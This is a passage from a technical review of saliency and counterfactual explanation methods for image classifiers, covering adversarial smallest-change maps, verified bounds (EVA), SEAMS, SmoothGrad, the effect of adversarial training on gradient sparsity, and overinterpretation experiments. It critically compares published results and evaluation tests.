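| Random ranking | 193.8 | 64.4 | 56.1 | 18.0 |
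| Greedy-AS | 82.8 | 98.0 | 44.0 | 31.6 |

On photographs, the counterfactual and the gradient had almost identical results, as expected if the smallest change mostly follows the gradient. Hsieh and colleagues also limited how many pixels the counterfactual could alter. Fong and Vedaldi's masks did far worse than random pixels when only the marked pixels could change. Those masks show where blurring lowers the score, and an attack need not succeed most easily in those regions.

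Greedy-AS, the method that Hsieh and colleagues propose, came first in every column. It builds a set of features in steps, choosing those expected to improve the Robustness-S value most when combined with random groups of other features. On digits, a simpler version that judged each feature separately did much worse, scoring 171.6 in the first column compared with 82.8 for Greedy-AS. Greedy-AS also marked important blank areas, such as the space to the left of a 1 where extra strokes would make it a 4 or a 7.

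### EVA and verified bounds

An adversarial example may exist even if an attack fails to find one. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) replaces the attack with a calculation that covers every permitted change at once. Its method, EVA, carries ranges of possible values through the network, layer by layer, to find limits that the class scores cannot cross.

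EVA uses these limits to bound what Fel and colleagues call the adversarial overlap, the largest lead that any rival class can gain over the original class when the input changes by no more than a chosen distance. If the overlap is negative, no change within that distance can alter the answer. To score a feature or a patch, EVA calculates the overlap first with the whole input free to change and then with it fixed, and takes the difference.

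In the linear example, suppose each feature may change by at most 0.5. The score can then fall from 5 to 1.5. If a is held fixed, it can fall only to 3.5, and if b is held fixed, it can fall only to 3. The importance scores are therefore 2 for a, 1.5 for b and 0 for c, in the same proportions as the gradient.

The guarantee covers the search, but the importance scores can still be inaccurate because EVA calculates an upper limit on each overlap, and the difference between two upper limits can be larger or smaller than the true difference. Tighter limits improved the maps. On digits, the deletion score (lower is better) fell from 0.148 with the loosest method to 0.089 with the tightest. The full calculation took too much computation for ImageNet networks, so Fel and colleagues used a version with no overall guarantee, which estimates the ranges at a late layer by sampling and applies the verified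 calculation only to the layers after it.

In their appendix, Fel and colleagues raise a problem for every test based on a ranking. For each number k, some set of k features allows the smallest adversarial change. They observe that this set can change drastically as k grows, so there may be no single map that is optimal for every k.

Suppose a model changes its answer if a falls by 3, or if b and c each fall by 1. The best single feature to change is a, because changing only b or only c isn't enough. The best pair is b and c, which needs an L2 change of 1.41, while any pair that includes a needs a change of 3. No single ranking can therefore put the best feature first and the best pair in the top two places.

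In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) train a network to produce rankings with the largest possible area under the insertion curve. They prove that such a ranking contains the best set of every size if the best n features always lie within the best n + 1, an assumption they state openly. When it fails, the highest-scoring ranking is a compromise, and a map that correctly identifies the best pair may lose points because its top-ranked feature is not the best single feature. A single deletion set or sufficient set is better tested at its own size, especially since the search that found it usually doesn't rank the features inside it.

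Fel and colleagues prove a partial guarantee. If the closest adversarial example is unique and lies exactly at the edge of the permitted distance, an exact version of EVA ranks the features changed in that example above all the others. Its sets of at least that many features are then the best possible. In the example with b and c, EVA would rank those two features first and be optimal for sets of two or more. But a smallest L2 change to a photograph usually alters almost every pixel slightly, so the guarantee covers only sets that contain almost the whole image.

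### Methods that optimise their own test

A method that optimises a quantity will tend to do well on a test of that quantity. Greedy-AS optimises Robustness-S, so its first place in the table mainly shows that its search works, as Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge. Fel and colleagues add that the method and the test use the same attack. If that attack works poorly on a set of pixels, the set will look robust in both the search and the test, even if another attack would succeed.

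Tests often favor methods built around the same measure. Some methods guarantee that their scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called completeness. Sarpong and Commey note that such methods trivially pass a completeness test. For language models, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) makes a similar point about Value Zeroing, which scores words by the effect of zeroing them. In theory, no other method could beat it on a deletion test that measured the change in probability. The paper counts changed answers instead, which may reduce that advantage.

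Tests that a method did not optimise give better evidence. Hsieh and colleagues also ran insertion and deletion tests with random replacement values. Greedy-AS had the best insertion score on all three of their datasets and the best deletion score on two, but another method, SHAP, clearly beat it at deletion on photographs. These tests are not fully independent of Robustness-S, because Hsieh and colleagues argue that improving it roughly improves a worst-case version of insertion and deletion.

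*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) shows that an optimised score can mislead. Its program adjusts a series of nested masks to maximise the insertion score directly. On ImageNet photographs with ResNet50, it reached 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method tested. Yet its maps were scattered fragments, and its deletion score was the worst in the comparison. Even when given an entirely black image, the optimiser could make the networks predict almost any requested class, with success rates from 93% to 100%. The masking itself created the evidence, as it did with the swirls on the rim of Fong and Vedaldi's cup.

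Zhang and McMillan propose checking a map against the network's internal channels. They identify the channels that supported the original answer by switching off the most influential ones until the answer's probability has halved, then repeat the insertion test with those channels off. If the map reflects the original computation, its score should fall sharply. On ResNet50, the optimised maps kept 82% of their score, while maps from all the other methods kept between 38% and 46%. With the optimised masks, the network was reaching the same answer through different channels.

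Their remedy blocks any optimisation step that would move the network's internal values further from those for the original photograph. Under its strictest form, the insertion score was 0.590, the share that survived fell to 42%, and the black image produced the requested class only 0.1% of the time. The internal check did not work on a vision transformer, where a version that hid image patches gave the optimised maps 45%, slightly below two ordinary methods. Zhang and McMillan say their measures can rank methods but cannot certify a map.

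### Sufficient pixels and sensitive pixels

SEAMS allows a direct comparison of sufficiency and sensitivity. Its search resembles Fong and Vedaldi's preservation game, but fills the area outside the mask with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same photograph. The distorted copy makes it harder for the search to rely on colours and textures that survive blurring.

In a photograph of a basket of strawberries, a sensitivity map tends to mark every strawberry, since altering any of them affects the output. SEAMS marks one or a few, because those are enough to produce the output, so either map would be wrong if read as the other kind.

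Trędowicz and colleagues tested the difference by attacking 100 correctly classified ImageNet photographs. The attack could change only the top 5% of pixels in each map, about 2,500 per photograph. The budget is the most any pixel may change, on a scale where 255 is the full range of brightness. The table compares SEAMS with input times gradient, which multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient. ViT-B/16 and DeiT-III-B/16 are vision transformers.

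| Map | ViT-B/16: smallest successful budget | ViT-B/16: success at 8/255 | DeiT-III-B/16: smallest successful budget | DeiT-III-B/16: success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAMS | 4/255 | 85.2% | 8/255 | 56.5% |
| Input times gradient | 2/255 | 97.5% | 4/255 | 61.2% |

The attack needed twice the budget on the pixels that SEAMS selected, and it succeeded less often. Trędowicz and colleagues take this as evidence that sufficient pixels are more stable than sensitive ones. Under Hsieh and colleagues' second assumption, that important pixels should be easy to attack, the same results would count against the pixels SEAMS selected. Neither interpretation is wrong, because SEAMS is not meant to find the most sensitive pixels.

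The evidence for a general difference is modest. At 8/255 the attack still succeeded on most photographs, and one gradient-based method, SmoothGrad, tied with SEAMS on DeiT-III-B/16. Another sensitivity method, DAVE, needed the same budgets as SEAMS on both networks. The comparison also did not include randomly chosen pixels, so it does not show whether the pixels SEAMS selected were harder or easier to attack than average.

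SEAMS did very well on tests of preservation, which it optimises for. When only the top 10% of pixels remained and the rest were filled with estimated values, the average probability of the original class was 74% on ViT-B/16 and 76% on DeiT-III-B/16. The best competing method reached 56% and 59%. The estimated values differ from the fill that SEAMS trains with, so the test does not simply repeat its training objective. The "pixel deletion" test in SEAMS also measures preservation, because it removes the least important pixels first and a higher score is better.

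Running the SEAMS search for longer made one of these scores worse. On a subset of 100 photographs, the probability with 10% of the pixels kept fell from 80% after 50 steps to 73% after 500. Trędowicz and colleagues explain that a longer search produces a smaller mask, which ranks fewer pixels. A test that always keeps 10% must include pixels that the search did not select.

### Matching the test to the claim

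Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Testing for it requires deciding which altered inputs to compare with the original, what response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. Those decisions depend on what the explanation claims. The table below applies this idea to smallest-change maps.

| Claim about the marked features | Suitable test | Result that counts against the claim |
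|---|---|---|
| Removing them changes the answer | Remove all of them together | The answer stays the same |
| They are enough for the answer | Remove everything else, using more than one baseline | The answer changes |
| The answer is especially sensitive to them | Robustness-S | Another set of the same size allows a smaller change |
| Fixing them guarantees the answer within a given distance | A verified bound with all other features free | An adversarial example within that distance |
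| The network used them in its original computation | Switch off the channels behind the original answer | The map's score survives |

The first two tests do not show that a set is minimal.

The choice matters in US lending, where a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant its "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues examine a bank's proposal to select these reasons by fixing the length of the list and picking the features with the highest average contribution relative to a baseline. They find that the form and purpose of the notice justify some parts of this procedure but leave others open. For the refused loan, a lender could name a sufficient set, such as income alone, or a deletion set, such as income and the loans. The phrase "principal reasons" does not specify which of these the applicant should receive.

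## Why does the smallest change fall on scattered pixels?

Elliott and colleagues point out that the smallest change that stops a classifier from labeling a photograph "bird" is spread across the image, not concentrated on the bird. A map of the change often looks like scattered dots. This is partly due to simple arithmetic that applies to any model with many inputs, and partly due to the way deep networks process images.

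### Many tiny changes

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. Suppose each value lies between 0 and 1, a linear classifier gives each one a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and the margin is 5. Moving every value by about 0.0033 in the direction that lowers the margin reduces the margin to zero, because 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.0033 is about 5. This change is smaller than one step between the levels in most digital photographs, which usually store each value in 8 bits, giving 256 levels about 0.0039 apart. Because all the weights have the same size, this even spread is the smallest change under both L2 and L-infinity.

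Now suppose the analyst wants to alter as few values as possible, and no value may move by more than 1. Each value can then lower the margin by at most 0.01, so it takes 500 values to reach zero. If the weights are equal, any 500 will do. A patch of 13 by 13 pixels, which contains 507 values, would be enough, but so would one value from each of 500 pixels scattered across the photograph. Far more choices are scattered than compact, and the search does not favour patches. If some weights are larger than others, the smallest set consists of the values with the largest weights, which may lie anywhere.

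Shuffling the pixels of a change leaves its L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity norms the same, because none of the four takes account of where a pixel is. A similar search works on real networks, even though they are not linear. *SparseFool* (2018) treats the decision boundary as nearly flat to find changes to a few pixels that alter a deep ImageNet classifier's predicted class.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this arithmetic to explain why adversarial examples exist. If n values each move by ε and the average size of a weight is m, the score can change by εmn, which grows with n even though the limit on each value stays the same. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate was 1.6%. Moving every pixel by a quarter of its range in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%. For a linear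 model, this change is exactly the most damaging one of its size, yet they report that people would not readily connect the pattern with the difference between a 3 and a 7. A map can therefore be both exact and unrecognisable even when the model is linear.

The formula overstates how quickly the effect grows with the size of the image, because weights usually shrink as the number of inputs rises. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) point out that networks normally start training with weights whose typical size is proportional to 1/√n. The total effect then grows with √n rather than n. Doubling the width and height of the photograph above would quadruple the number of values and halve the weights, so each value would need to change by half as much, or about 0.0017.

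Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this for a wide class of untrained networks, then checked it on trained ones. They enlarged photographs from 32 by 32 pixels to as much as 256 by 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained a separate network for each size. The copies added no information, and the networks were equally accurate at every size. But the L1 size of the gradient still grew with the square root of the number of input values, and the networks became easier to attack, so the number of pixels matters even when the content of the picture stays the same.

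### What deep networks add

A second reason, given by Elliott and colleagues, is that small changes can grow as they pass through a network. Each layer multiplies its input by a set of weights, so a pattern that every layer enlarges grows exponentially with depth. Suppose that each of 19 layers enlarges one faint pattern by a factor of 1.3 and shrinks another to 0.9 of its size. After the last layer, the first is about 146 times its original strength, and the second has fallen to about 14%. A search for the smallest change will favour the first pattern, because much less of it is needed, even if only the second resembles part of a bird.

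Depth alone does not produce this growth. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in many kinds of untrained network with the usual starting weights, the typical size of the gradient does not depend on the number of layers. Their proof does not rule out growth after training or at particular inputs, and an analyst searching for a smallest change would be working with a trained network and a particular input.

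Another cause is that many networks shrink the image from layer to layer, and some ways of shrinking it treat neighbouring pixels unequally. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves across the image two pixels at a time, so every block of four pixels has the same weights applied in the same positions. Even in a uniform image, one pixel in each block has a gradient of −1 and the other three have a gradient of 1, which creates a regular pattern unrelated to the picture's content.

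*Saliency strikes back* (2023) traced the gradient back through networks layer by layer and found more of this fine-grained pattern closer to the input. Its measurements suggest that max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window, contributes to the pattern. Average pooling, which takes the mean of the values, reduced it. The network really is more sensitive to one pixel than to the pixel beside it, but this difference comes from how the network is built, and the pattern would appear in maps of very different photographs.

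### SmoothGrad and the meaning of the noise

The smallest L2 change often follows the gradient, so much of its scatter may come from the gradient. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues consider two explanations for noisy gradient maps in *SmoothGrad* (2017). The maps may be faithful, and the pixels that seem random to a person may be central to the model's answer, for instance because they carry signals that predict the class. Or the gradient may vary so sharply between almost identical images that its value at any one of them means little.

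The second explanation is that many networks are piecewise linear, so the gradient jumps wherever two linear pieces meet. Smilkov and colleagues added faint noise to a photograph and tracked the gradient of one pixel along the straight path from the original to the noisy version. The two photographs looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image on the path correctly. The pixel's gradient still changed significantly, even compared with the largest gradient in the image.

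Their remedy, SmoothGrad, adds different random noise to each of about 50 copies of the image and averages the gradient maps. Suppose one pixel has a gradient of 3 in half of the copies and −3 in the other half, while another has a steady gradient of 1. Averaging cancels the first pixel's gradient and keeps the second's. The averaged map is useful for finding what matters across similar images, but it omits the fact that, in every copy, the network is three times as sensitive to the first pixel as to the second.

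Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye on 200 randomly chosen photographs and found the averaged maps more coherent than plain gradients. They call their explanation of the noise in gradient maps a conjecture. Averaging might sharpen a map for other reasons, such as the added noise affecting some textures more than others.

*The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) gives stronger evidence that gradients jump. In an untrained network, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs halves with every layer. After 24 layers it is about one in 17 million, so the gradient at one input is no guide to the gradient at another. Residual networks such as ResNet50 have shortcuts that let information skip layers. With the usual normalisation, their correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as one over the square root of the depth. Balduzzi and colleagues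 expect the jumps to become less severe during training, so these figures do not describe trained classifiers.

In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) developed a method that finds every point on a straight line at which a network switches to a different linear formula. They applied it to trained networks, along lines between images and adversarial versions of them. The lines crossed many linear pieces, and the gradients along the way differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument would have been exact if both ends of each line had been in the same linear piece.

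Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the linear explanation rests on a false assumption. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found evidence for the explanation, since the average size of a network's gradients almost perfectly predicted how easy the network was to attack. Both results can be right, because Simon-Gabriel's team compares averages across many networks, while Sotoudeh and Thakur compare gradients at different points for a single image. The gradient may therefore be a good guide to the size of the smallest change but a poor guide to which pixels it alters.

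In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) directly tested the idea that noisy maps are faithful. They replaced the top-left corner of every training photograph with a square of random pixels, then trained a network on the altered photographs. Its accuracy hardly changed. The random square could not help identify the object, but the network's gradient maps marked it anyway. Kim and colleagues conclude that gradient maps can be untruthful.

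Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. If a pixel's gradient is not zero, changing that pixel changes the network's score, so the network depends to some extent on the random square. A map that marks the square therefore describes the network correctly. But it would mislead anyone who reads it as showing which pixels are useful for the task, just as a map of Wilming and colleagues' model would mislead anyone looking for the signal.

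Kim and colleagues suggest that the noise arises because networks fail to filter out irrelevant features. In 100 photographs, they switched off the network's internal activity for either the object or its background. Switching off the object's activity lowered the margin far more, yet the network seemed to pass both kinds of activity from layer to layer to a similar extent. When they traced the gradient back through a larger network, small values on the background grew at each layer and became prominent in the final map, much as Elliott and colleagues' account of depth predicts.

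It is still unclear how much of the noise affects the network's answers. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes it as uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the model or limitations of the method.

### A penalty on changes inside the network

Elliott and colleagues tested the proposed causes by blocking one of them. If small changes scatter because they exploit patterns that grow inside the network, a search that limits internal growth should find changes that are less scattered. If the arithmetic of many pixels also matters, the changes should remain tiny. Their search minimises

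(M(x′) − T)² + λ′ × Σ ‖C⁽ˡ⁾(x′) − C⁽ˡ⁾(x)‖² + λ × ‖x′ − x‖²

Here x is the original photograph, x′ is the altered one, and M(x′) is the margin of the original class after the change. T is a target below zero, so the first term pushes the search past the decision boundary. The middle term is the perceptual penalty, where C⁽ˡ⁾(x) is the network's internal values at layer l and the sum covers the layers the analyst selects. The last term is the squared L2 size of the change. Most of the experiments used T = −2, λ′ = 10,000 and λ = 1.

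The table shows what the penalty adds, with σ standing for the width of the blur that Elliott and colleagues apply to the map.

| Test | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Localisation error (lower is better) | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Deletion, no blur (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Deletion, σ = 2.5 (lower is better) | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Insertion, no blur (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 |
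| Insertion, σ = 2.5 (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Pointing game, all objects (higher is better) | 81.2% | 85.1% |
| Pointing game, difficult cases (higher is better) | 62.9% | 69.0% |

The localisation test compared a hand-drawn box with a box around the largest connected bright region of each map. A map failed if the overlap between the boxes was less than half of the total area they covered. The difficult cases in the pointing game are photographs where the object fills less than a quarter of the image and an object of another class is also present.

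The penalty improved every score in the table. Without it, the smallest-change map scored slightly worse on both the deletion and insertion tests than a baseline that doesn't use the network, which is the clearest sign of how little the original maps revealed. The baseline marks the pixels that blurring the photograph changes most. With σ at 2.5, it scored 0.14 for deletion and 0.59 for insertion. With the penalty, the smallest-change map beat the baseline on both tests.

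With the penalty in place, increasing the map's blur from σ = 0 to σ = 5 improved its insertion score from 0.54 to 0.63 but worsened its deletion score from 0.07 to 0.12, probably because the two tests favour different shapes. Insertion reveals pixels on top of a blurred photograph, and blurring the map more widely fills the gaps between dots, so the network receives connected patches sooner. Deletion turns pixels grey, and scattered grey dots may disrupt the network as a pattern in their own right, much as the swirls on Fong and Vedaldi's cup did. The map with neither blur nor penalty fits this account, since its deletion score of 0.10 was slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.11 but its insertion score was the worst in the comparison.

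The other tests are weaker evidence about scatter. The pointing game used a σ of 48, wide enough to merge most dots into a few broad areas, so it measures roughly where the changes lie, not how scattered they are. The localisation gain may be slightly too large, because Elliott and colleagues chose which layers to penalise using 1,000 of the 2,000 test photographs. On those 1,000, one way of drawing the boxes gave an error of about 0.43 when the penalty covered a band of middle layers and 0.57 when it covered only the last layer. With no penalty, the same method gave an error of 0.50 on all 2,000 photographs, so penalising the wrong layer may be worse than penalising none.

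Even with the penalty, people could not see the changes. Elliott and colleagues conclude that both explanations are partly correct. Limiting growth inside the network moves the changes towards the object, but a photograph has so many pixels that slightly altering a large number of them can still change the answer.

However, the experiment does not isolate growth with depth as the cause. A penalty on internal changes also makes it harder for the search to cross into linear pieces with very different gradients, so the improvement could come partly from avoiding those jumps. The penalty leaves the network and its decision boundary unchanged, but the search now finds a change that is small mainly in its effect on the network's internal values, rather than the smallest change to the pixels.

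### Sparser maps from adversarial training

Another way to get a tidier map is to train a different network. In adversarial training, an attack alters the training images to cause as much error as possible within a set limit, and the network learns to classify the altered images correctly. Researchers noticed that networks trained this way have gradient maps with fewer bright pixels, which tend to follow the shapes of objects. Goodfellow and colleagues had already observed in 2014 that adversarial training made a network's weights more localised and easier to interpret.

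The arithmetic at the start of this section suggests why. An attack that can move every value by up to ε can change a linear score by at most ε times the L1 norm of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values. A network can therefore limit the damage by reducing that sum. The earlier model has weights of 4, 3 and 0. A second model with weights of 5, 0 and 0 has the same L2 norm, 5. If each feature can move by 0.5, the attack lowers the first model's score by 3.5 and the second's by only 2.5. If the two models fit the data equally well, adversarial training will favour the second, which uses a single feature.

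This preference depends on the attack's norm. An attack with an L2 limit of 0.5 lowers both models' scores by 2.5, so neither has an advantage. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed that the same reasoning holds approximately for neural networks when the attack is small. Training against small L-infinity attacks therefore resembles ordinary training with an added penalty on the L1 norm of the gradient.

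Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a more exact version. They ask which classifier this kind of training selects when several classifiers have the lowest possible average error, as measured by the training loss. Their answer is one that minimises

average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α × complexity of f

∇f(x) is the gradient of the classifier f at an input x, and the average is over the data. The complexity of f measures how large a network's weights must be to represent f. The number α reflects the strength of weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, relative to that of the adversarial training.

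The proof covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and two classes. It describes what happens as the numbers of training examples and neurons grow without limit, while the attack and the weight decay shrink towards zero at matching rates. It assumes that training finds the best solution or comes very close to it, and that the data could fall anywhere in the input region. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that photographs do not meet this last condition, because real images occupy only part of the space of possible images. The proof's objective also matches standard adversarial training only for particular measures of error, and the one most image classifiers use is not among them.

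Lunk and colleagues therefore tested whether the result extends further. They trained a ResNet18 on small photographs five times at each of several attack strengths, and examined ResNet50 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. In both cases, adversarial training lowered the average L1 norm of the gradient and brought more of its values close to zero. Even training with weak attacks had this effect, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary photographs.

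A lower L1 norm could mean only that every gradient value had shrunk by the same factor, which would leave the map looking the same. To rule this out, they used Hoyer sparsity, which ignores overall scale. It is 0 when all the values have the same size and 1 when only one value is nonzero. The weights 4, 3 and 0 score about 0.45, and the weights 5, 0 and 0 score 1. Training with stronger L-infinity attacks raised Hoyer sparsity for both ResNets.

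The best evidence for the L1 explanation comes from changing the attack's norm. When Lunk and colleagues trained the ResNet18 against L2 attacks, Hoyer sparsity fell slightly as the attacks became stronger. Weight decay without any attack had little effect. Adversarial training alone is thus not enough to produce sparser gradients, and the effect depends on the attack's norm, as the theory predicts.

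The effect was modest in the networks closest to the theorem, which had one hidden layer and were trained to tell frogs from ships in photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Hoyer sparsity was about 0.12 after ordinary training, 0.20 after adversarial training and 0.22 with the objective from the proof. Random numbers drawn from a bell curve, one for each of a photograph's 3,072 values, would score about 0.2. In the adversarially trained ResNet50, most gradient values were very close to zero but few were exactly zero. Its maps look sparse partly because faint values appear black.

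The theorem also does not explain why, in the original observation, the bright pixels gather along the outline of an object. An L1 penalty can reduce the number of pixels that stand out, but shuffling those pixels would not change the penalty, so it cannot by itself explain where they fall. Their location probably depends on the photographs and on how the network combines neighbouring pixels, neither of which the proof describes.

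The result is about gradients, but it should also apply to smallest-change maps to the extent that the smallest L2 change follows the gradient. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that adversarially trained networks crossed up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary ones for the same change in input, so the smallest change should follow the gradient more closely in adversarially trained networks.

Adversarial training produces a new model with different weights and a different decision boundary. A sparse map of the new model does not show that the original model's scattered map was wrong, because the original may really have been sensitive to all those pixels. SmoothGrad and the perceptual penalty change what the map measures without changing the model, so their maps can still be evidence about the original.

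Retraining can be worthwhile for someone who is free to choose the model. Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* that counterfactual images require robust models, since a search on an ordinary model tends to find adversarial examples. Their counterfactuals make subtle changes specific to the new class, and the researchers used these images to find cases where ImageNet classifiers relied on misleading features of the training photographs.

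Sparser maps can have drawbacks, though. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) found that adversarial training made maps more stable when the input changed slightly, but could make them less stable relative to changes in the model's output. Smoothing the network's internal feature maps during training restored that stability and kept the maps sparse, but it also meant changing the model further.

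## Do the scattered pixels and words carry real evidence?

A scattered map may show patterns that a classifier learned from its data, or patterns that exist only because a search hid the rest of the image. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021) tried to distinguish the two in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*. They say a classifier overinterprets an image when it finds strong evidence for a class in parts that mean nothing to a person.

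### Classifying a photograph from 51 pixels

Most of their experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, such as dogs, ships and aeroplanes. They trained three kinds of convolutional network and ran backward selection, which repeatedly hides the pixel whose removal least reduces the network's confidence. They replaced hidden pixels with the average value across the data. Among photographs that a network classified with at least 99% confidence, the sets of pixels that preserved this confidence averaged about 25 pixels, or 2.2% to 2.5% of the image. These sets look like a few coloured dots on a plain background.

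Carter and colleagues then kept the last 5% of the pixels in every photograph, about 51 of them, and hid the rest. They showed these subsets to the original networks and also trained new networks on only such subsets. For comparison, they repeated both tests with 5% of the pixels chosen at random. The table gives the accuracy on test photographs.

| Trained on | Tested on | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
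|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole photographs | Whole photographs | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Whole photographs | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
| Whole photographs | Random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Random 5% | Random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

The search keeps the pixels that best preserve the network's confidence in its own answer, so if it succeeds, the original networks will be as accurate on the selected pixels as on the whole photographs. The result is informative because so few pixels are enough. On average, the networks were even slightly more confident about these subsets than about the whole photographs.

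The main evidence that the pixels are useful beyond the network that chose them comes from training new networks on them. A new ResNet18 came within a quarter of a percentage point of the accuracy of one trained on whole photographs. It should have learned little if the subsets worked only by exploiting the original network.

People struggled to classify photographs from the subsets. Four volunteers each classified 100 photographs with 5% of the pixels visible, then the same photographs with 30% and 50% visible. Their average accuracy was 19.2%, 40.0% and 68.2%. Guessing would give 10%, and people usually reach about 94% on whole photographs. The comparison with the new networks is uneven, because those networks had trained on thousands of subsets and the volunteers had seen no examples. The volunteers also weren't tested on randomly chosen pixels, so the results don't show whether the selected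 pixels mean less to people than any other 5% would.

On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues used their faster, gradient-based search, removing 100 pixels at a time. Inception v3, another convolutional network, needed an average of 9% of a photograph's pixels to keep 90% confidence. For a pizza, the remaining pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light they consisted of sky.

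A new Inception v3 trained on only the selected 10% of each photograph's pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for whole photographs. But Carter and colleagues report in their supplement that random pixels did almost as well, at 64.5%. When the network had five guesses, random pixels did slightly better than the selected ones, at 85.4% against 83.7%.

### What retraining can prove

The random subsets show most clearly that scattered pixels can carry real evidence about an object, even when there are too few to form a recognisable picture. The pixels' positions reveal nothing about the photograph, so a network that classifies half of these subsets correctly must be using the colours of just 51 pixels.

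The selected subsets are harder to interpret. The search chose which pixels to keep based on the original network's classification of each photograph, so the choice of pixels may itself encode the label, whatever their colours.

In an extreme case, a search might keep only one pixel from each image, in the first column for an aeroplane, the second for a car, and so on. A new network could then learn to predict the class from the pixel's position. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) proves that a model trained to select features can encode the label this way with a single feature per input, if there are at least as many features as classes. Backward selection isn't trained to encode the label, but the features it keeps could still do so.

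Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured how much the positions of masked pixels reveal on their own. They made masks of CIFAR-10 photographs from several gradient-based maps, then trained a ResNet18 on the masks without any pixel values. Its accuracy reached almost 80% for one of the maps, compared with 85% for a network that saw full images. For example, if the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, and the map marks the object, the position of the hidden pixels reveals the answer.

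Rong and colleagues did not use backward selection, so their figure does not apply directly to the subsets in the overinterpretation study. The direct check would be to train a network on the positions of those subsets alone. Carter and colleagues do not report doing this, but they did train new networks on subsets chosen by a different kind of network.

| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on whole photographs | New ResNet20 | New ResNet18 | New VGG16 |
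|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.6% | 92.6% |

Carter and colleagues take these results to support the view that the subsets contain signals that are valid for any network. But the accuracy depends almost entirely on which network chose the pixels rather than which one was trained on them. A ResNet20 scores 92.5% when trained on whole photographs and 94.9% when trained on the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 chose. Those pixels cannot contain more evidence about the object than the full photograph, so the improvement most likely comes from ResNet18's own prediction, which influenced its choice of pixels. Likewise, a new ResNet18 does worse than usual when trained on pixels that ResNet20 chose, because it inherits ResNet20's mistakes.

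The ImageNet results also fit this account. A subset that conveys the original network's answer helps with a first guess, but when that answer is wrong, it helps little with the other four guesses.

Retraining shows that the subsets contain a pattern linked to the label that a network can learn. The results don't show whether the new networks use the positions of the pixels, their colours or both. Retraining also cannot show that the original network used the same pattern when it saw the whole photograph, and Carter and colleagues note that a network trained on subsets may rely on different features.

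Rong and colleagues reduced the leak by disguising the mask. They filled each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which made it much harder to tell which pixels were original. Rankings of attribution methods then became more consistent. The correlation between the ranking from removing the most important pixels first and the ranking from removing the least important first rose from −0.01 with a fixed fill to 0.61 with the disguised fill. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) nevertheless reports that this remedy leaves other weaknesses, since the test still depends on masks derived from the attribution map.

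### How the search affects which pixels appear

If the selected pixels were strong evidence for the class, other networks should often classify them correctly. One ResNet18 classified its own subsets with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, trained on the same photographs from a different random start, reached 25.8% on those subsets, while ResNet20 reached 29.2% and VGG16 27.5%. Carter and colleagues conclude that the data contain many different patterns that a network might learn to use. The low figures would also make sense if the subsets worked partly as a code, because a new network can learn the code during training, but an existing network was not trained on it.

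The search program also affected where the selected pixels were. ResNet20's subsets clustered along the bottom border of the photographs because many pixels tied for removal and the program broke the ties in a fixed order. When Carter and colleagues added tiny random amounts to the scores to break the ties, the selected pixels moved towards the centre. The clustering therefore doesn't show that the network pays special attention to the border.

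The gradient-based search selected yet another set of pixels, mostly near the edges of the CIFAR-10 photographs. On ImageNet, the same search also tended to select pixels near the borders, and Carter and colleagues inferred that Inception v3 relies heavily on backgrounds. The CIFAR-10 result weakens that conclusion, because some of the concentration near the borders may come from the search itself.

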